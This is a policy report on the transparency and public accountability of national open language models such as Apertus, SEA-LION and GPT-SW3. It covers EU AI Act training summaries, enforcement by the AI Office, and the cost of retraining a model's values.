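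The GPT-SW3 papers give sources, weights and filters, but not the finished text. OpenEuroLLM's home page links to a catalogue of training data and to code for every stage. AI Singapore publishes SEA-LION's data mixtures, test scores and labelling guidelines, but it can't publish what Alibaba used to train Qwen. TII released a sample of Falcon's early English data and has published less about its recent fine-tuning.

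The projects differ even more in what they publish about values. Only Apertus has a charter that critics can quote when they challenge its builders. Critics of SEA-LION have to start from the rule on "tradition and regulation" in its safety tests, and critics of GPT-SW3 have to start from a table of data weights.

### The AI Act's training summary

EU law requires one public disclosure from developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, they must publish a summary of their training content, using a six-page template from the European Commission. They give their name and the kinds of data in the model, then report on any public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and machine-generated text they used. In the last part, they explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

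Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, wrote 242 questions for scoring developers' public summaries of training content. An assessor scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards transparency, while usefulness depends on whether people can find and understand the information. The assessor leaves out questions that don't apply, so a developer that used no private data loses no points for not describing any.

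In January 2026, three researchers found only five documents to score. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of them work, scored Apertus 1.5 in August.

| Model | Developer | Transparency, % | Usefulness, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.0 | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9 | 97.1 |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash (Poland) | 88.0 | 71.1 |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0 | 94.7 |
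| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3 | 24.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | 54.2 | 61.0 |

Apertus fell from the best scores in the first group to a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, but one section caused nearly all of the drop. According to the lab's assessment of Apertus 1.5, the summary states that the team used web crawlers but gives no details about them. The section on crawled data therefore scored 2.35 per cent for transparency, compared with 100 per cent for version 1.0, when most of its questions apparently didn't apply. The other seven sections scored almost the same as before. A plain average of the eight would be 83 per cent, so the lab's total evidently gives more weight to sections with many questions.

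The crawling was probably done for the new image training. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses, and Xu and colleagues describe fetching the pictures from a very wide range of sites.

Blankvoort and colleagues invited the developers to discuss the first scores, and at the time of writing only the Apertus team had replied. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. Yet in the second assessment, for version 1.5, the section on the document's presentation received the same score, and the section on general information gained about half a point for transparency.

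Most other developers' public summaries are no better. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. The lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, so there is apparently no public summary for Alibaba's Qwen models, which both Apertus and SEA-LION relied on.

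### Why the summary leaves out values

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* states that the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights and to help people exercise their rights over personal data. Neither purpose requires disclosing the criteria a judge model used to score answers. If the Apertus team rewrote a clause of the charter and retrained the model on the same prompts, the model might answer political questions differently, but its summary could stay the same word for word.

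The template comes closest to values in its section on which other models generated training data. For both versions of Apertus, the lab marked parts of this section as not applicable, which suggests that the summaries declared no such data. But version 1.5 was trained on text from other models, as its technical report discloses. The Apertus team may have read the section narrowly. The lab gave the section full marks for correctness, so its scores may depend more on how well a developer completes the form than on whether the answers are true.

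The Commission may not notice such a gap either. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific advisers.

### Which duties apply to which model

The Act covers developers anywhere in the world if they offer a model in the EU, and a download counts. European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 training operations as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Developers of free and open models owe only a copyright policy and a training summary. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Estimating computing as six operations per parameter per token gives quite different results for the five projects:

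- The larger Apertus model took about 7 × 10^24 operations and first came out in September 2025, so both duties apply now. The team publishes its summary without claiming that this satisfies any obligation.
- Prelude 9B came out in December 2026 and would pass the threshold after about 1.9 trillion tokens, so both duties very likely apply to it too.
- The largest GPT-SW3 took about 8 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold. Even if it counts as general-purpose, its developers have until August 2027.
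- AI Singapore probably owes nothing for the Qwen edition of SEA-LION 4. A developer who adapts another company's model takes on these duties only by using more than a third of the original computing, and AI Singapore used far less.
- Falcon's early versions have until August 2027. For later ones, much depends on whether the Commission accepts TII's own licence as free and open. If it doesn't, TII must also document its models for the authorities and appoint a representative in the EU.

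The third and fourth cases suggest that the Act may do less to make national models accountable than some hope. The national builder of an adapted model has the fewest duties, even though such a model inherits the most from abroad.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over model developers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the office can demand documents, require access to models for testing, order developers to correct faults, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine would be about 40 per cent of OpenEuroLLM's budget. The office can also have a model taken off the market, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

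Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It isn't clear whether any of these companies builds a national model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. With so few people, the office is unlikely to spend much time on a small university model.

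The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool that any person or company can use for AI systems the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. Complaints about a model's developer go through a separate channel for businesses that build on the model. Both kinds of complaint must allege a breach of the Act, so a Swede who objects only that GPT-SW3 learned too much from Flashback has no grounds for one.

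### Parliaments, auditors and courts

The clearest examples of such questions come from Singapore's Parliament, where a ministry answered each one. In Switzerland, the charter doesn't seem to have come before Parliament, but any member can ask the Federal Council about it, and the Council must reply.

Citizens can obtain some of the same information. Swiss freedom-of-information law covers the federal universities, so a resident could ask ETH Zurich for the minutes of meetings about the charter. Vinnova, as a state agency, must normally hand over the reports it holds on GPT-SW3. People in the EU can ask the Commission for the technical annex to OpenEuroLLM's grant, though it may withhold commercial secrets. Singapore and the UAE have no general freedom-of-information law.

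An auditor needs a standard to judge against, and only Apertus has a written one for values. The Swiss Federal Audit Office could check whether the builders followed that document, which is familiar work for auditors. For example, it could find that the team released the larger version 1.5 model without the charter stage, and ask why the report's abstract gives a different impression. It could hardly rule on whether "steady, careful steps" is good advice.

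A court challenge requires a violated legal right, so a voter can't sue over a model's answers favoring gradual reform. But if a canton used a model to help decide applications and the model treated Muslims worse than others, a rejected applicant could challenge the canton's decision, and the judges could examine the model's part in it. The canton would be the defendant, and the universities might never appear in court.

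None of the five projects describes an outside ethics board with power over its model's values. The Apertus team has a manual safety review that can block a release. The team also gives outside evaluators early access to the model, including versions with the refusals removed, because anyone can remove them from an open model after release. The review covers weapons, insurgency, sexual abuse, hacking, disinformation, health advice and defamation, but has no heading on neutrality, minorities or the contested clauses of the charter.

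### Objections that changed a model

Withdrawing funding is the strongest sanction against any of these projects. Apertus, for example, uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources for AI, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges that the allocation is debated (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). But a funder who disliked one clause of its charter could hardly cancel a supercomputer grant over it. Retraining would be a more proportionate remedy, and for the smaller Apertus model the whole charter stage takes two hours.

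Outsiders have already prompted changes to Apertus several times. Users of version 1.0 complained that it broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. The benchmarks had not detected this, so the team added an automatic measure of repeated phrases to its tests. When the larger version 1.5 model invented tool results, the company OnPrem.ai traced the problem to a wrong setting, which the team corrected before the release.

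Internet providers got the fastest response. While the team was downloading images for version 1.5, its software kept retrying addresses on security blacklists. Providers then blacklisted an internet address shared by CSCS users. This could have disrupted unrelated research on the same supercomputer. The team stopped the downloads and built a filter with the centre's security staff. In its first full run, the filter rejected fewer than one download in 10,000.

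Website owners who blocked AI crawlers had a much larger effect on the training data, because the Apertus team removed their pages. The Singaporean writers' refusal may have kept novels and poems out of SEA-LION's data, but the ministry never said this was the reason.

In each case, the objectors had evidence of a fault, control over something the builders needed, or a recognised way to refuse. The writers and website owners could object to the use of their own work, but this gave them no say over what the model learned from everyone else's.

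A political objection did succeed in Taiwan, where the national academy took its test model offline within days after users complained publicly about the National Day answer. The mistake was easy to check, and almost nobody in Taiwan would have defended it. Someone who objects to the Apertus charter's preference for gradual change has a harder task, because many Swiss people share that preference and the model is working as its builders intended.

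### Changing a copy instead of the original

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a disappointing institution, which were to complain and try to change it (voice) or to leave (exit). Open models make exit unusually attractive, because anyone who leaves can take a complete copy and change it. Some defenders of open models therefore see little need for a vote on values. Each voter has little influence over a shared model, and a minority may lose every vote, but it can change its own copy without persuading anybody.

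Lavrovsky told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus and more than 100 derivative versions. One is a version of SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built on Apertus because it could see exactly what data had gone into the model. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes a chatbot that an international group built in seven weeks. These projects were meant to add languages or create products, so they show that people can adapt Apertus, but not that anyone has done so to settle a dispute about values.

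The computing power citizens need depends greatly on what they want to change, though the usual objection is that few have enough computing power or skill. The table uses the GPU hours the Apertus team reported and commercial prices of about $3.60 to $10 per GPU hour, as implied by Sanders and Schneier's valuation.

| Change | GPU hours | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the system prompt | None | Nothing beyond running the model |
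| Repeat the charter stage with different principles, 8B | 256 | $900 to $2,600 |
| Repeat general preference training, 8B | Up to 1,150 | $4,100 to $11,500 |
| Repeat version 1.5's extra pretraining, 8B | 225,000 | $0.8 million to $2.3 million |
| Repeat version 1.5's extra pretraining, 70B | 1.5 million | $5.4 million to $15 million |
| Repeat the final training run of version 1.0 | 6 million | $22 million to $60 million |

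A trade union, a newspaper or an association of Muslim women could afford any of the first three. They could also afford to run the result, since a compressed version of the 70B model fits on a single 96 GB chip. The cheapest change may also be the most powerful, since a single instruction greatly shifted many models' answers on human rights. Skill is a bigger obstacle than money, because somebody has to write the new principles, run the published code and check that the model hasn't become worse at everything else. Most people would need an organisation to do this for them, as they do to get anything out of a parliament.

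The person affected by a model often isn't the one running it. Ibrahim reports that in Ticino, the cantonal migration office benefits most from translation by Apertus. A migrant whose papers go through that office can't choose which model translates them, and running a better version on her own laptop wouldn't help her case. The canton has the right to modify the model but may have no reason to.

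The same freedom lets people remove protections. Anyone can retrain a copy to refuse less or to treat a minority worse, and the AI Act would hardly apply, because it measures changes by computing and changing a model's values takes very little. Repeating the charter stage takes about a thousandth of the computing used for the smaller model's latest pretraining, far below the one-third at which someone who modifies a model acquires duties of their own.

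The right to modify a model is a good substitute for a vote when a group wants a chatbot for its own members, but not when a public office imposes its choice on everyone it serves. Requiring the office to publish the model version and system prompt it uses would help. Ticino's parliament could then question the cantonal government about them, and the government could correct a bad instruction the same day, without waiting for the next model release from Zurich and Lausanne.
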